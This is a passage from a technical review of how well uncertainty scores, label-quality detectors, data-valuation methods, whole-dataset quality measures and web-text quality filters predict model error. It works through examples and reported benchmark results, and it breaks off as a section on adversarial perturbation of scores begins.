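Siahkali and colleagues make an assumption that suits noise better. The classes keep their frequencies, and no image moves further than a distance ρ. If moving an image by one unit changes the network's lead by at most L, then

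error rate on noisy data ≤ loss on clean data + L × ρ.

The loss here counts an error as 1 and a correct prediction with a lead below 1 as a fraction of an error. This gives an upper bound on the error rate without any noisy labels, but it requires a value of ρ based on knowledge of the camera or sensor. For a network that reacts strongly to small changes, the bound can easily exceed 100%, which makes it useless.

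### Language models with noisy questions

For a language model, feature noise can be a typing error, a different wording or an irrelevant sentence in the question. In *Reconsidering LLM Uncertainty Estimation Methods in the Wild*, Bakman, Yaldiz and colleagues (2025) tested 19 uncertainty scores on altered questions. Most scores separated wrong answers from right ones about as well when the questions contained typing errors or followed an earlier conversation. Prompts designed to mislead the scores made them much worse at this.

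They also found that most scores were very sensitive to the choice of rejection threshold when it was chosen on data that differed from the data in use. In the image results too, the ranking of predictions holds up better than the meaning of a fixed score. The ranking can also weaken, as ranking by plain confidence did for Khallaf and Sharoff's text classifiers when the domain changed.

Other language-model results also concern detection. Ni and colleagues trained Mistral-7B on a set of multiple-choice school science questions, then tested whether its uncertainty could be used to distinguish these from questions in other sets. On one set of easy science questions, training with DAPPr gave an AUROC of 0.95, compared with 0.53 for ordinary training. DAPPr also improved calibration on the original questions, reducing ECE from 11.3% to 3.1%. However, the AUROC doesn't measure how many of the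 unfamiliar science questions the model answers correctly.

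## Quality scores and confidence when training labels are wrong

Unlike noise in a test image, wrong training labels change the trained network, so researchers can score both each training label and each prediction of the resulting network. A label-quality score is an estimated trust annotation, which means the method computes it without a list of the wrong labels.

George, Nodet and colleagues (2024), in *Mislabeled examples detection viewed as probing machine learning models*, define an ideal score of this kind, which ranks training examples by the true probability of the recorded label given the features. Under this score, mislabelling is a matter of degree. If 99% of patients with certain readings are healthy, a correct record of an ill patient with those readings looks exactly like an error. George and colleagues therefore count a label as wrong if its true probability is below some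 sensible threshold. Nobody knows these probabilities in practice, so every method needs a substitute.

### Disagreement with held-out predictions

*Confident Learning* (2019) uses the predictions of a network that hasn't trained on the example in question.

1. Split the training data into parts, train on all but one of them, and predict the remaining part. Repeat until every example has a prediction. The original work used four parts, according to *Making Binary Classification from Multiple Unlabeled Datasets Almost Free of Supervision* (2023). Without this step the network could simply have memorized the wrong label and would agree with it.
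2. For each class, take the examples with that label and average the probability that the network gives to the class. This average is the threshold for the class.
3. For each example, find the class whose probability reaches its threshold. If there are several, take the most probable one.
4. Flag the example if this class differs from its label.

Here are eight pictures of cats and dogs.

| Recorded label | Probability of cat | Probability of dog | Counted as |
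| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| cat | 0.9 | 0.1 | cat |
| cat | 0.8 | 0.2 | cat |
| cat | 0.7 | 0.3 | cat |
| cat | 0.2 | 0.8 | dog |
| dog | 0.1 | 0.9 | dog |
| dog | 0.1 | 0.9 | dog |
| dog | 0.4 | 0.6 | neither |
| dog | 0.6 | 0.4 | neither |

The threshold is 0.65 for cats and 0.70 for dogs. The method flags the fourth picture, because its dog probability of 0.8 reaches the dog threshold. It doesn't flag the last picture, although the network leans towards "cat" there too, because 0.6 is below 0.65. Scaling the counts so that each label adds up to its four pictures gives an estimate of one wrong label in eight. (The appendix of *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks* (2021) prints the threshold of the recorded class in the formula, where step 3 needs that of the other class.)

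*Confident Learning* is only roughly correct in saying that the method depends on the ranking of the probabilities and not on their values. If the last picture's cat probability rises from 0.60 to 0.69, the order of all eight pictures stays the same, but the picture passes the cat threshold and the method flags it.

### Loss and its history

The simplest training-based score is the loss on the recorded label, where a high loss suggests that the label is wrong. But a large network eventually fits wrong labels too, so their loss also becomes low. Several methods therefore score examples over the whole course of training, since networks tend to learn common patterns first and exceptions later.

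The *area under the margin* (AUM) is the sum, over training, of a margin: the network's raw output for the recorded class minus its highest raw output for any other class. Suppose the margin is 1, 3, 4 and 5 at four points in training for a correctly labelled picture, and −3, −2, 1 and 4 for a mislabelled one. The final margins are similar, but the sums are 13 and 0. A *forgetting score* counts how often the network switches from predicting the recorded label to predicting a different one.

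These sums have no natural cut-off between correct and wrong labels. To set one, AUM's developers added an extra class and assigned a random part of the training data to it, so that those labels were certainly wrong, then used the scores of these examples as a reference. George and colleagues note that this works only if the real errors resemble the invented ones.

### The value of an example

Data valuation asks how much an example contributes to performance. The *leave-one-out* value of an example z in a dataset D is

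v(D) − v(D without z),

where v is usually the accuracy on held-out data. A negative value means that the model does better without the example.

This measure fails when the data contain duplicates. Suppose accuracy is 50% without two identical examples and 90% with either or both of them. Removing one changes nothing, so both have a value of zero. The *Shapley value* avoids this by also averaging the contribution of z over smaller subsets of the data. Across all possible orders of adding the examples, each duplicate adds 40 points when it comes before its copy, which is half the time, and nothing otherwise, so each gets a value of 20 points. The *Banzhaf value* also averages over subsets but weights them all equally, while the Shapley value gives more weight to very small and very large ones. Both values require training a great many models unless they are approximated.

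*Data-OOB* (Kwon and Zou, 2023) proposed a score that takes less computation. It uses a random forest, a collection of decision trees that each train on a random sample of the data and leave out the rest. An example's score is how often the trees that left it out predict its recorded label. The score therefore measures held-out agreement, much like confident learning, rather than a change in performance, although Kwon and Zou present it as data valuation. They warn that duplicates are also a problem for this score, because a tree that has trained on a copy with the same wrong label will tend to predict that label.

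### Finding wrong labels and finding useful examples

Jiang, Liang and colleagues (2023) compared eleven data valuation methods in *OpenDataVal*. Their main tests used logistic regression and 1,000 training examples from each of six two-class tabular datasets. They either flipped the labels of 5% to 20% of the examples or added Gaussian noise to the features of the same share, and ran each test 50 times. A clustering algorithm split the examples into two groups by value, and the group with the lower average value counted as flagged. They scored the flags by F1, the harmonic mean of precision and recall (the share of the degraded examples that a method flags).

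They also tested whether the values identify useful examples. In the removal test, they deleted the most valuable examples first, so a good score should make accuracy fall quickly. In the addition test, they added the least valuable examples first, so a good score should keep accuracy low for as long as possible. The table gives their summary for five methods, each compared with random scores.

| Method | Wrong labels | Noisy features | Removal | Addition |
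| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Leave-one-out | no better | no better | better | better |
| Data Shapley | better | better | much better | much better |
| AME | no better | no better | much better | better |
| LAVA | no better | much better | better | better |
| Data-OOB | much better | better | no better | much better |

AME estimates average contributions with a sparse regression, and LAVA compares the distributions of the training and validation data. With 20% flipped labels on one physics dataset, Data-OOB had an F1 of 0.65, compared with 0.53 for the next best method and 0.29 for random scores. But it often did worse than random in the removal test. Data-OOB gives a mislabelled example a low value because its label conflicts with the trees' predictions. A typical, redundant example gets a very high value because its label matches all of their predictions, even though removing it would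 hardly affect the model.

The removal test deletes good examples, so it doesn't measure the benefit of cleaning. Kwon and Zou ran the opposite test, changing 10% of the labels and then deleting the lowest-valued examples first. On the pol dataset, with 10,000 training examples and an F1 of 0.88, accuracy rose from 87.9% to 90.9%. On jannis, where F1 was only 0.33, deleting 80% of the data lowered accuracy by 0.3 points. Much of that dataset was evidently redundant, which limits how much any single label can affect accuracy.

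### Does cleaning lower the error?

*Benchmarking noisy label detection methods* (2025) uses the share of wrong labels that a detector misses as a proxy for the benefit of cleaning, on the grounds that relabelling can't repair an error that nobody found. This assumes that somebody will correct the labels the detector flags. The share missed limits how many labels can be repaired, but the measure treats all wrong labels as equally harmful.

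*AQuA* (Goswami, Sanil and colleagues, 2023) measured how well methods detect wrong labels and, separately, whether removing the flagged examples improves a classifier trained on the rest. Its 2,400 experiments covered 17 datasets of images, text, tables and time series, with no added label noise and with four kinds of artificial noise at rates of 2%, 10% and 40%. Four methods flagged suspicious labels: AUM, confident learning, SimiFeat (which compares an example's label with those of its nearest neighbours) and CINCER (which uses margins and similar examples). The following results are for uniform noise on five of the datasets, and all figures are F1 scores times 100, averaged over the noise rates.

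| Dataset | Classifier, no cleaning | SimiFeat detection | Classifier after SimiFeat | Confident learning detection | Classifier after confident learning |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CIFAR-10 | 63.2 | 76.7 | 63.4 | 45.6 | 36.9 |
| Clothing | 82.5 | 76.5 | 83.2 | 76.6 | 85.4 |
| Dry beans | 89.5 | 82.2 | 78.6 | 42.1 | 60.6 |
| Car evaluation | 83.8 | 84.1 | 81.1 | 77.4 | 66.5 |
| Crops | 33.1 | 73.1 | 37.9 | 16.3 | 7.3 |

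Across all datasets, SimiFeat was the best at detecting wrong labels, but cleaning with SimiFeat, CINCER or AUM made no significant difference to the classifier. Confident learning ranked last both in detection and in classifier performance after cleaning. Goswami and colleagues conclude that deep networks are reasonably robust to label noise.

The detection figures need a baseline, though. They average the F1 for wrong labels and the F1 for correct labels, weighted by the number of each. A detector that flags nothing would get 97.0 at 2% noise, 85.3 at 10% and 45.0 at 40%, an average of 75.8. Under uniform noise, AUM's figure is within 0.6 points of this average on 14 of the 16 datasets in the results. It probably flagged almost nothing there, which would explain why the classifier didn't improve. A detector that flags every label would average 8.3, so confident learning, with 16.3 on the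 crop data, presumably removed most of the training set. Poor detection therefore explains part of the AQuA result. Car evaluation is a better example of the gap between detection and classifier performance, because SimiFeat and CINCER both detected well above the baseline (84.1 and 83.5) and both made the classifier worse. But on heartbeat recordings, CINCER detected well (88.4) and raised the classifier's score from 73.2 to 80.1.

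George and colleagues compared ten detectors on 19 text and tabular datasets, judging them mainly by the final classifier's test loss. Their more realistic labels came from imperfect automatic rules, such as keywords that mark a message as spam. For comparison, they also gave 30% of the examples a random label, which makes about 15% of the labels wrong in a two-class task. They scaled the loss so that training on all the noisy data scores 200 and training on only the correctly labelled examples scores 100.

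Relabelling the 10% least trusted examples usually gave a lower loss than relabelling a random 10%, so the scores carry useful information. Filtering, which removes the least trusted examples, also helped most of the time, but only when George and colleagues chose the settings on validation data with clean labels. With noisy validation labels, filtering brought no improvement, and the selected settings usually removed nothing. This makes sense, because a model that reproduces the errors of the labelling rules scores well on labels from the same rules. Anyone with clean labels could train on them directly, which George and colleagues regard as a basic flaw of filtering.

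Detectors with a higher AUROC for wrong labels tended to go with a lower final test loss, but the correlation was mild. Results with random labels also didn't predict results with rule-based labels.

The strongest evidence for cleaning training data comes from *Find, Count and Fix Wrong Labels from a Trained Model* (2026). Removing the examples flagged as mislabelled and retraining raised test accuracy in all 22 noisy settings, by 11.6 points on average. Removing the same number of random examples changed accuracy by between −1.7 and +1.8 points, so the gain didn't come from the smaller training set. On clean data, the method removed at most 1.2% of the examples and accuracy hardly changed.

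| Method | Removed labels that were wrong | Accuracy after retraining |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Training loss | 75.3% | 85.8% |
| Confident learning | 84.6% | 90.3% |
| The new method | 93.7% | 90.2% |

Accuracy was much higher at 85% precision than at 75%, but no higher at 94%. The lists may also differ in how many wrong labels they miss, which precision doesn't measure. Confident learning did well here after coming last in AQuA, so a detector's results on one benchmark are a poor guide to its results on another. Results also depend on which network produces the score. In *An Adaptive Data cleaning Framework for Noisy Label Detection* (2026), the confident-learning software Cleanlab gave unstable results on CIFAR-10, perhaps because its flags came from a different network than the one the cleaning was meant to help.

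### Why a correct flag may not matter

In *Efficient Banzhaf-Based Data Valuation for k-Nearest Neighbors Classification*, Zhang, Oettershagen and colleagues (2026) compare data values for a classifier that predicts the majority label among the five training examples nearest to the input. They flipped 5% of the labels in 12 datasets and flagged the 5% of examples with the lowest data values. A "soft" Shapley value, which credits an example for raising the share of neighbours with the correct label, was among the best at finding the flipped labels. Their own Banzhaf value, which uses the "hard" criterion of whether an example changes the majority, found fewer.

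They then flipped the labels of the lowest-valued examples and measured accuracy. With the soft values, accuracy often stayed the same over the first few flips, even though many of those examples were mislabelled. With the hard Banzhaf values, accuracy rose significantly, even though the examples weren't always the ones whose labels Zhang and colleagues had flipped earlier.

This is because correcting a label changes the result of a vote only if it changes the majority. If four of five neighbours have the correct label, correcting the fifth raises the correct share from 0.8 to 1 but leaves the majority the same. In a region where all examples belong to one class, random flips at a rate of 5% produce a wrong majority among five neighbours with a probability of only 0.12%, compared with 32% at a flip rate of 40%. The benefit of correcting scattered errors can therefore grow from almost nothing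 when they are rare to a large gain when they are common. *Noise-Aware Framework for Correcting Corrupted Labels* (2026) reports that, on data with 44.1% wrong labels, correction raised the classifier's F1 by 42% from a starting value of 58.7.

Systematic errors behave differently. Suppose the 5% of wrong labels all belong to one recognizable group, for example every husky photographed in snow, which somebody labelled "wolf". All the neighbours of a new husky in snow then have the wrong label, so the classifier gets the whole group wrong. If the group is equally common in the test data, this adds 5 percentage points of error instead of 0.12. These labels are also much harder to find, because the neighbours, the held-out predictions and the early stages of training all agree with them. Detectors based on disagreement are therefore best at finding the errors that the surrounding data would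 have outvoted anyway. (The vote is exact only for nearest-neighbour classifiers. A large network can memorize a single wrong label, which may then affect predictions close to it.)

Cleaning can also do harm by removing rare but correct examples. Suppose a detector flags 100 examples, of which 90 are wrong labels in large classes and 10 are correct examples from a class with only 20 members. Its precision is 90%, yet removing the flagged examples halves the small class. George and colleagues found that filtering usually made the classes less balanced. Filtering each class separately, the obvious remedy, made little difference to the loss in their tests, so class size is at most part of the problem. Filtering can also remove unusual examples from a large class.

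Data cleaning sometimes has little room to improve a model. On MNIST, accuracy is already close to its ceiling before cleaning, as *An Adaptive Data cleaning Framework for Noisy Label Detection* notes. *Identifying Suspected Mislabeled Apps in Google Play Application Removal Prediction* (2026) tried to clean data on 870,514 apps, but its three detectors agreed on only 7,598, under 1%. None of the removals improved the model. The test labels came from the same process and contained the same errors, so a small improvement may also have gone undetected.

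### Confidence after training on wrong labels

For uniform label noise, one can calculate what should happen to the network's confidence. Let q be the true probability of a class for some input, k the number of classes and p the probability that a label is replaced by one of the others. The share of noisy labels that name this class is then

q′ = q × (1 − p − p/(k − 1)) + p/(k − 1).

With ten classes and p = 0.3, a probability q of 1 becomes q′ = 0.70, 0.95 becomes 0.67 and 0.60 becomes 0.43. If a network learns these shares exactly, its confidence on clean test images is far too low. But q′ rises with q as long as p is below (k − 1)/k, which is 0.9 here. The network therefore predicts the same classes as before and ranks its predictions in the same order, so its accuracy and failure AUROC don't change.

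This fits the MNIST table at the start, where mean confidence was slightly below 1 − p at every flip rate p above zero. Confidence there fell as the flip rate rose, and it tracked the error rate largely because the error rate rose with the flip rate.

*How many LLM-labelled rows does a decision encoder need, and how wrong can the labels be?* (2026) measured the same effect in a model that assigns probabilities to a set of options. The noise was either spread evenly over the options or confined to easily confused pairs.

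| Training labels | Mean confidence minus accuracy (points) | ECE |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Clean | +6.6 | 7.0% |
| 10% wrong, spread evenly | −4.6 | 6.4% |
| 20% wrong, spread evenly | −12.3 | 13.1% |
| 40% wrong, spread evenly | −24.3 | 24.4% |
| 20% wrong, confusable pairs | −7.2 | 8.9% |

The models trained on clean labels were overconfident, and all the models trained on noisy labels were underconfident. Expected calibration error (ECE) doesn't show this change because it ignores the direction of the gap between confidence and accuracy. At 10% noise, ECE is even slightly better than with clean labels. Each noisy-label result comes from a single run. The data used for the final temperature scaling also contained wrong labels, so it isn't clear how much of the shift happened during training.

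An earlier study, *Perceptual quality-based model training under annotator label uncertainty* (Zhou, Prabhushankar and AlRegib, 2023), trained the same kind of network on CIFAR-10 with the original labels and with labels from human annotators, about 40% of which were wrong. It tested the network on corrupted images and on rotated images. These are the results for the plain network.

| Test images | Training labels | Error rate | Mean entropy |
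| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Corrupted | Original | 25.0% | 0.384 |
| Corrupted | Human | 36.0% | 2.172 |
| Rotated | Original | 55.4% | 0.675 |
| Rotated | Human | 64.5% | 2.398 |

The wrong labels raised both error and entropy on each kind of image, but entropy did not track error across the two kinds. The network trained on human labels has three times as much entropy on corrupted images as the other network has on rotated ones, although its error rate is far lower. Entropy depends more on how the network was trained than on how often it is wrong, so an entropy threshold from one network would be useless for the other. Monte Carlo dropout gave almost the same figures as the plain network.

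Zhou and colleagues treat lower entropy as better throughout, which is hard to justify for a network that makes many mistakes. Their proposed remedy gives several labels to images of low visual quality. On corrupted images, it lowered the plain network's entropy from 2.172 to 1.222, but the error rate rose from 36% to 42%. Uncertainty improved by their criterion, but a user who relies on entropy as a warning would be worse off.

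Neither of these two studies reports failure AUROC, so they can't show whether wrong labels damage the ranking of predictions. The formula suggests that uniform noise alone need not damage it. Systematic noise should be worse. If 60% of the huskies in the training set are labeled "wolf", a network that fits the labels calls huskies wolves with a confidence of 0.6. If all of them are, its confidence can approach 1, and the mistake ranks among its most confident predictions. Memorized wrong labels could have a similar effect on a smaller scale. One could test whether systematic noise is worse by training networks on random and on systematic label errors at the same rate, then comparing their failure AUROC on clean test labels.

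### Calibrating on wrong labels

A network trained on clean labels can also lose its calibration if the labels used to adjust its confidence are wrong. *Confidence Calibration of Deep Learning Systems* points out that wrong labels change the measured accuracy in each confidence bin but not the mean confidence. A well-calibrated network then looks overconfident, and temperature scaling makes it underconfident.

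If the noise is uniform and its rate is known, one can recover the true accuracy q in a bin from the measured accuracy q′ by inverting the formula for q′ above. This requires only the average noise rate in each bin, and estimating that rate is much easier than identifying which labels are wrong.

*LWCal* (2026) instead applies a label-quality score to the calibration data. It found that three standard methods for adjusting confidence (Platt scaling, isotonic regression and beta calibration) can become unreliable when labels are wrong. Its own method gives less weight to examples whose label contradicts the model's held-out prediction, but either the label or the prediction could be wrong. When the model is confidently wrong and the label is right, the method gives less weight to an example that would have revealed the overconfidence. A second version uses a more conservative adjustment when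 contradictions are frequent, which should limit the damage if the model is poor.

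## Whole-dataset quality measures and model error

Some measures score a whole dataset, for example by the share of its cells that contain a value, whereas a label-quality score applies to one training example. Like the trust value of a whole network, a whole-dataset score can't rank a model's predictions. At most, it can track how the error rate changes across datasets or versions of a dataset.

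### Six measures for ten rows

Suppose a clinic has ten records for training a classifier that predicts illness from age, smoking and blood pressure.

| Row | Age | Smoker | Blood pressure | Recorded class |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 40 | yes | 130 | healthy |
| 2 | 60 | no | missing | ill |
| 3 | 50 | no | 120 | healthy |
| 4 | 30 | Y | 125 | healthy |
| 5 | 20 | no | 150 | ill |
| 6 | 50 | yes | missing | healthy |
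| 7 | 60 | no | 145 | healthy |
| 8 | 40 | Y | missing | healthy |
| 9 | 50 | yes | 140 | ill |
| 10 | 50 | yes | 140 | ill |

The patient in row 5 is really 70, and the patient in row 7 is really ill. "Y" means yes. Somebody entered the last patient twice. The other entries are correct.

| Measure | Formula | Value |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Completeness | filled feature cells ÷ all feature cells | 27/30 = 0.90 |
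| Consistent representation | 1 − entries to respell ÷ all entries (smoker column) | 1 − 2/10 = 0.80 |
| Feature accuracy (age) | 1 − average error ÷ average true value | 1 − 5/50 = 0.90 |
| Label accuracy | 1 − wrong labels ÷ rows | 1 − 1/10 = 0.90 |
| Uniqueness | (distinct rows − 1) ÷ (rows − 1) | 8/9 = 0.89 |
| Class balance | 1 − imbalance ÷ worst possible imbalance | 1 − 2/10 = 0.80 |

With two classes, the imbalance is the difference in their sizes, here 6 − 4 = 2. The worst case is 10, when every row is in one class. With more classes, the imbalance is the sum of the differences over all pairs.

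The numeric accuracy score depends on where the scale starts. If a thermometer is off by 5 degrees and the true average is 20 °C, its accuracy is 0.75 in Celsius but 0.98 in kelvins. Small numeric errors can also matter a great deal. *A Survey on Data Quality Dimensions and Tools for Machine Learning* (Zhou, Tu and colleagues, 2024) mentions the postal code 79200 recorded in place of 80000. The deviation is only 1%, but a letter sent to the wrong code won't reach its intended address.

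Feature accuracy and label accuracy also require the true values. A reader can't tell from the first table alone that the age in row 5 is wrong. In an experiment, these two measures are therefore a form of oracle assignment and nearly the same as severity.

### Degrading one dimension at a time

*The effects of data quality on machine learning performance on tabular data* (Mohammed, Budach and colleagues, 2025) measured how much each of these six aspects, or *dimensions*, matters. The journal version covers 19 algorithms, but the results below are for the original 15, five each for classification, regression (predicting a number) and clustering (grouping similar rows without labels). Each task had three datasets. The classification datasets covered German credit applicants (1,000 rows), Indonesian women's choice of contraception (1,473) and customers leaving a telephone company (7,032).

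They degraded one dimension at a time, in steps of 0.1, and averaged five runs. For classification and regression, they degraded the training data alone, the test data alone (which represents the data a model meets in use), and both. The classifiers were logistic regression, a support vector machine, a decision tree, k-nearest neighbours and a small neural network. The table shows the main classification results, measured by F1 averaged over the classes. Its values are approximate because most of the results were published as curves.

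| Dimension | Training data degraded | Serving data degraded | Both degraded |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Completeness | No significant loss below 40% missing | Faster loss, down to worse than always guessing the largest class | Less loss than with serving data alone |
| Feature accuracy | Little loss at first, then a steep fall (below 0.8 on the contraception data) | Steady loss, about 10% at 0.5 for the linear models | Much like training data alone |
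| Label accuracy | At most 10% loss at 0.8 for most algorithms | Apparent loss of about 10% at 0.8 | F1 falls, then rises again when most labels are wrong |
| Consistent representation | Little loss | Slight, slow loss | Less loss than with serving data alone |
| Uniqueness | Little loss down to 0.2 | Little loss | Little loss |
| Class balance | Little loss until the imbalance is large | Little loss, sometimes a gain | Little loss until the imbalance is large |

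Lower completeness, feature accuracy and label accuracy therefore raised error most, in regression as well as classification. Uniqueness and consistent representation had the least effect on classifiers. Most models on the larger datasets hardly changed even at a uniqueness of 0.2, where each row appears five times on average. On the small credit dataset, however, the neural network got worse with only 5% duplicates. *Automatic Quality Assessment of Datasets for Machine Learning* (2025) also found that completeness and accuracy had a large effect on performance.

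Two of the label results concern the measurement more than the model. The drop in performance with wrong test labels is only apparent, because predictions are checked against corrupted labels. The clustering algorithms did not use the labels, but their measured performance fell as label accuracy fell because Mohammed, Budach and colleagues compared the clusters with the corrupted labels. They note this and rate the real effect as low.

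### One quality score, different losses

The algorithms differed most clearly on a dataset of used Volkswagens, where the task was to predict the price. Random noise in the training prices made decision trees and random forests much worse, while linear regression's performance stayed almost constant at the same label accuracy.

This follows from how much each method averages out label noise. For linear regression with d coefficients and n training rows, label noise with standard deviation σ shifts the predictions by about σ√(d/n). The car data have about 12,000 training rows, so with 50 coefficients the shift is only about 0.06σ. A fully grown decision tree can have a single training row in a leaf, so its prediction there carries all the noise in that row's label. A random forest averages over many trees, which removes only part of the noise.

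The advantage of linear regression disappears on a dataset of house prices with 79 features and about 1,170 training rows. Converting the 46 categorical features into columns could easily produce 300 coefficients, which would give a shift of about 0.5σ. Linear regression's performance did drop suddenly there when features were noisy, while ridge regression, the same model with a penalty on large coefficients, avoided the drop. Mohammed, Budach and colleagues left most other settings at their defaults, so tuning them, for example by limiting the depth of the trees, could change the losses again.

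The type of damage also matters when the amount is the same. In *Out in the Wild*, Papastergios and Gounaris (2025) damaged 10%, 20% or 40% of the rows in 67 datasets by removing values, multiplying numbers by 10, 100 or 1,000, or swapping categories. They studied the effect on TabPFN, a network trained once on over 100 million synthetic tables, which uses a new table's training rows as context to make predictions without further training. The damage changed the network's internal representations of even the clean rows. A simple linear classifier could still separate the classes of the clean rows about as well after values were removed or multiplied, but had more trouble after categories were swapped. The experiments mainly concern the representations and don't give the resulting error rates.

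### Why one combined index predicts little

The six measures can be averaged into a single grade, but datasets with the same grade can produce very different models. For the ten patients, the average is 0.88 with all three features included in feature accuracy. A dataset with a label accuracy of 0.6 and perfect scores otherwise averages 0.93, and so does one with a uniqueness of 0.6 and perfect scores otherwise. With two classes, the first dataset's label accuracy is close to 0.5, the level at which the classifiers in the tabular study did worse than random guesses in the right class proportions. A model trained on the second would probably perform normally, unless the dataset is small.

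Other weights could fix this example, but Zhou, Tu and colleagues say that the field has no standard metrics and that each project can choose its own combination of measures and weights. Label noise also hardly matters for linear regression on the car data, so weights that suit that model would be wrong for a decision tree on the same data.

An index may also count the same defect several times. *Unfolding Data Quality Dimensions in Practice* (Papastergios, Ehrlinger and Gounaris, 2025) compares the checks in seven open-source quality tools with the dimensions in an international standard. It links the check for missing values to accuracy, completeness and accessibility. Terms also differ between tools, so "completeness" can refer to a check for empty cells or to a count of the rows.

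Even within one dimension, the measure usually ignores which feature is damaged. The ten-patient table has a completeness of 0.90 because three blood pressures are missing, and it would have the same completeness if three smoker entries were missing instead. But the missing smoker entries would hardly matter to a classifier that relies almost entirely on blood pressure, while the missing blood pressures would remove the decisive information. Weighting each feature by its importance to the model could reflect this difference, but the result would then describe a particular model and dataset together.

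I find the comparison of training and serving data the most damaging for any such index, because here better quality can mean more error.

 

Suppose the true relation is y = 10x, where x is a temperature, and the thermometer always reads 5 degrees too high. A model trained on these readings learns y = 10 × reading − 50 and makes no errors on new readings from the same thermometer, although feature accuracy is only 0.75 (at a true average of 20 °C). If the thermometer is then repaired, the accuracy of the serving data rises to 1, but every prediction is 50 too low. Such changes are common, since people regularly update the procedures that clean their data, as *The effects of mismatched train and test data cleaning pipelines* notes. The tabular study found a milder form of the same effect, in which missing values in the serving data did less harm to models that had also trained on missing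 values.

### Auditing and repair

It is reasonable to argue that these measures are meant to find and fix bad data, and that they don't need to predict model error to do so. The tools that Papastergios, Ehrlinger and Gounaris examined check data against stated requirements, for example that a value lies within a range or that a timestamp is recent. If an insurer needs every customer's birthdate, an empty cell is a defect whatever its effect on a model. Removing the second copy of row 10 also makes sense if the clinic uses the table to send invoices.

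This defence works better for single measures than for an index. A failed range check identifies the cells that need attention, but nobody can tell from an average of 0.88 what to repair. Advocates of quality measurement also tend to make stronger claims. Zhou, Tu and colleagues write that existing studies show a causal link between better training data and better model performance, but they also acknowledge that some quality frameworks rest on hypotheses about outcomes that haven't been tested on several datasets.

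In one case, a quality measure may predict error fairly well. In the tabular study, F1 fell almost linearly as the feature accuracy of the serving data fell. Mohammed, Budach and colleagues suggest measuring this slope once for a fixed model, then using it to estimate the drop in F1 at other quality levels. This requires a good estimate of the feature accuracy in service, and the damage must be spread over the features in much the same way as when the slope was measured.

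### Quality scores for language-model training text

Developers of language models score web documents for quality and discard the low-scoring ones before training. A direct test of these scores is to train models on text filtered at different minimum scores and compare the models' errors.

Nait Saada, Bethune and colleagues (2025), in *Removing Noise, not Finding Gold*, study the usual method:

1. Choose a small reference set of good documents.
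2. Convert these documents and a sample of web documents into vectors, and train a classifier to tell the two groups apart.
3. Give every web document the classifier's estimated probability that it belongs to the reference set. This is its quality score.
4. Keep the top fraction k of the web documents and train the language model on them.

They trained models with 350 million parameters on filtered web text and tested them on ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions. With four of the five reference sets, accuracy generally rose as the filter became stricter. These were OpenOrca (mostly model-written answers to instructions), KnowledgePile, a mixture of instructions and simple explanations, and ARC-Easy itself. ARC-Easy gave the highest accuracy, as one would expect, since it was also the test. With the fifth set, a collection of mathematical web pages, accuracy fell when the filter was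 too strict, probably because the remaining text was too specialized.

Stricter filtering often made the models worse at predicting the text of the reference set. With OpenOrca and KnowledgePile, a strict filter could even lead to a higher loss on that text than no filter at all. This is surprising if one thinks of the score as similarity to the reference set. But an ideal classifier ranks documents by the ratio

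r = (frequency in the reference set) / (frequency on the web),

so it prefers documents that are typical of the reference set and also rare on the web.

For example, suppose half of the reference set is encyclopedia text and half is worked explanations, while 25% of web documents are encyclopedia text, 1% are worked explanations and the rest are neither. The ratio of reference share to web share is 2 for encyclopedia text and 50 for explanations. When web documents are ranked by this ratio, the top 26% contains all of both types, the top 2% contains equal amounts of each, and the top 1% contains only explanations. A rough stand-in for the loss is the average, over reference documents, of −log of the share of the training data that is of the same type. It is 3.0 without a filter, 1.6 for the top 26% and 0.7 for the top 2%, but it grows without limit as the selection shrinks to the top 1%.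 Accuracy can still keep rising if the test questions resemble worked explanations.

Nait Saada and colleagues found this pattern when they split KnowledgePile into ten groups by score. Stricter filtering steadily lowered the loss on the highest-scoring group and sharply raised it on the lowest. The highest-scoring group was also closest to the ARC-Easy questions.

They then tested whether filtered text can be better than the reference text. They scored web text with OpenOrca, took the top 20% as a new and much larger reference set, and filtered the web again with it. A model trained on the top 1% of the result reached 53.8% accuracy, compared with 50.1% for a model trained on the new reference set. The second, stricter filter reduced error, but the "high-quality" set was itself lightly filtered web text, so the result is weaker evidence that filtered text can be better than carefully curated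 documents.

Nait Saada and colleagues also tested whether the score measures quality in a more general sense. If some text is cleaner, training on it should sometimes give a lower loss on the dirtier text than training on the dirtier text itself, because clean text is easier to learn from. This mostly held when they created the dirtier text by shuffling the words of some documents. It did not hold when they used the classifier's scores, so they conclude that these scores capture something closer to style or subject.

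Results in other languages are mixed. *From Data to Device* (2026) found that, among German models with 2.7 billion parameters, those trained on text that simple filters had rejected did worst on German tasks, and those trained on text that passed the filters did considerably better. Prioritizing text with a high score for educational value also helped. In French, whether the quality score was useful depended on the reference data used to train the classifier. *Assessing the Role of Data Quality in Training Bilingual Language Models* (2025) compared two classifiers after 30,000 training steps. Filtering with the one trained on DCLM, a large filtered web dataset, improved performance on a set of core benchmarks, while filtering with the one trained on FineWeb-Edu, a collection of educational web text, left it about the same as without filtering. The second classifier may have been too simple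 to recognize educational text.

Strict filtering can also mean training a model on the same text repeatedly. *Toward Cross-Lingual Quality Classifiers for Multilingual Pretraining Data Selection* (2026) trained models with 1 billion parameters on 103 billion tokens (words or parts of words). Arabic had so little text that the top 10% had to be copied ten times. A change in accuracy could then come from the repetition as well as the quality of the text. Nait Saada and colleagues avoided this by always keeping enough text to train without repeats.

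Leaked test questions are a more serious problem for the claim that high-scoring text lowers error. *Gaperon* (2025) mixed 35 benchmark documents into 99,965 web documents and ranked them all with several quality classifiers. The classifiers that led to more efficient training also tended to rank the benchmark documents higher. Keeping only the top 5% of documents makes any leaked test document among them 20 times as common in the training data, which is roughly what happened with the DCLM classifier. Some of the measured gain from filtering could therefore come from memorized answers. Repeating the comparison between filtered and unfiltered training after removing all known test material from the web text could show how much.

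## Scores under adversarial perturbation

An attacker can make a score less predictive of a model's errors in three ways. A *misclassification attack* alters an input so that the model gets it wrong, and the score may or may not indicate the error. A *score attack* alters an input to change its uncertainty score and can leave the prediction unchanged. A *poisoning attack* adds bad examples to the training data, which later damages the trained model's predictions. A score can be robust to one of these attacks but not another, so a claim of robustness has to specify the attack.

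### Changing the score but not the prediction

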